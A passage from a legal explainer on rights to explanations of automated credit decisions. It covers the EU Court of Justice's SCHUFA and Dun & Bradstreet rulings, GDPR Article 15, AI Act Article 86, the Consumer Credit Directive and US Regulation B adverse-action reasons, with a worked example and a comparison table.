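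In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. This makes it harder for banks to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve each refusal.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice decided otherwise in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles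 that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result.

The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the court ruled that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Publishing IMPACT's regression coefficients would not have satisfied this rule had it applied in Washington. The court suggested that telling a person how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. This comes very close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, along with their weaknesses. For example, a bank might comply by telling an applicant about her income when the real problem is her street. She could reply that the court wanted people to be able to contest decisions, and that this information doesn't help her do so.

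The court also ruled that a company can't withhold the information just because it considers it a trade secret. The company has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much that person may see. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever trade secrets are involved.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to query a model and to learn how far equally good models disagree about them. The passage about different data gives some support to a right to query. The case for disclosing disagreement between models is weaker because it rests largely on Recital 71, which calls on institutions to reduce the risk of errors.

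Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an institution bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, even when an employee makes them. It applies if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She may ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

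It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect in practice. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that the EU adopted in 2026 and that is available on EUR-Lex, kept 2 August 2026 as the general date for the AI Act but postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the postponed provisions include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. These rules apply only from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III to the Act, which include credit assessment. A bank could argue that until then no system legally counts as high-risk, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that legislators postponed the duties of developers and users but not her right.

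For ordinary consumer loans this may not matter. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and Górski argues that Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive does. Under that provision, a lender that uses automated processing to assess a consumer must explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer may also give her point of view and ask for a review. Member states had to apply the directive from November 20, 2026. It doesn't cover mortgages, so a homebuyer may still need Article 86.

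### What American lenders must tell applicants

American law is older and more specific. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal, with no exception for complex models. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must name the principal reasons, and they must be factors it actually considered or scored. It can't just tell her that she failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low.

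This rule requires the lender to give its motivating reasons, so it matters legally whether an explanation is faithful to the model. If a bank's explanation method cites an applicant's debts when the model relied on her address, the letter breaks the rule even if her debts would have justified a refusal. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender must disclose a factor even when its connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious, but need not explain how or why the factor counted against her.

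The reasons can still depend on the lender's method. The commentary allows a lender with a points system to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. Suppose she gets 10 points for income and 12 for debts. The averages for all applicants are 30 and 25, and the averages for those who just passed are 15 and 22. Her shortfalls are

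- compared with all applicants: income 20, debts 13
- compared with those who just passed: income 5, debts 10

One method ranks income first and the other ranks debts first, and both are lawful. The comparison with applicants the bank barely accepted is probably more useful to her, because it shows where she differs from them.

| Rule | Explanation of the model | Justification of the decision |
|---|---|---|
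| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Yes: how the system used her data to reach the result | No |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Not expressly | Not expressly, but she can contest the decision before a person |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Yes: the logic of the assessment and its effect on the decision | Not expressly, but she can ask for a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | In part: the system's role in the decision | Perhaps, if the "main elements" of a decision include the reasons for it |
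| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | In part: the main factors it actually used | No |

An applicant could therefore learn under several of these rules that her address counted against her, without having a right to know why it should. Regulation B's *effects test* has been the closest thing in American credit law to a duty of justification. If a lender's rule put a protected group at a disadvantage, even unintentionally, the lender had to show that the rule met a legitimate business need. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, proposed removing that test but keeping the duty to give reasons.
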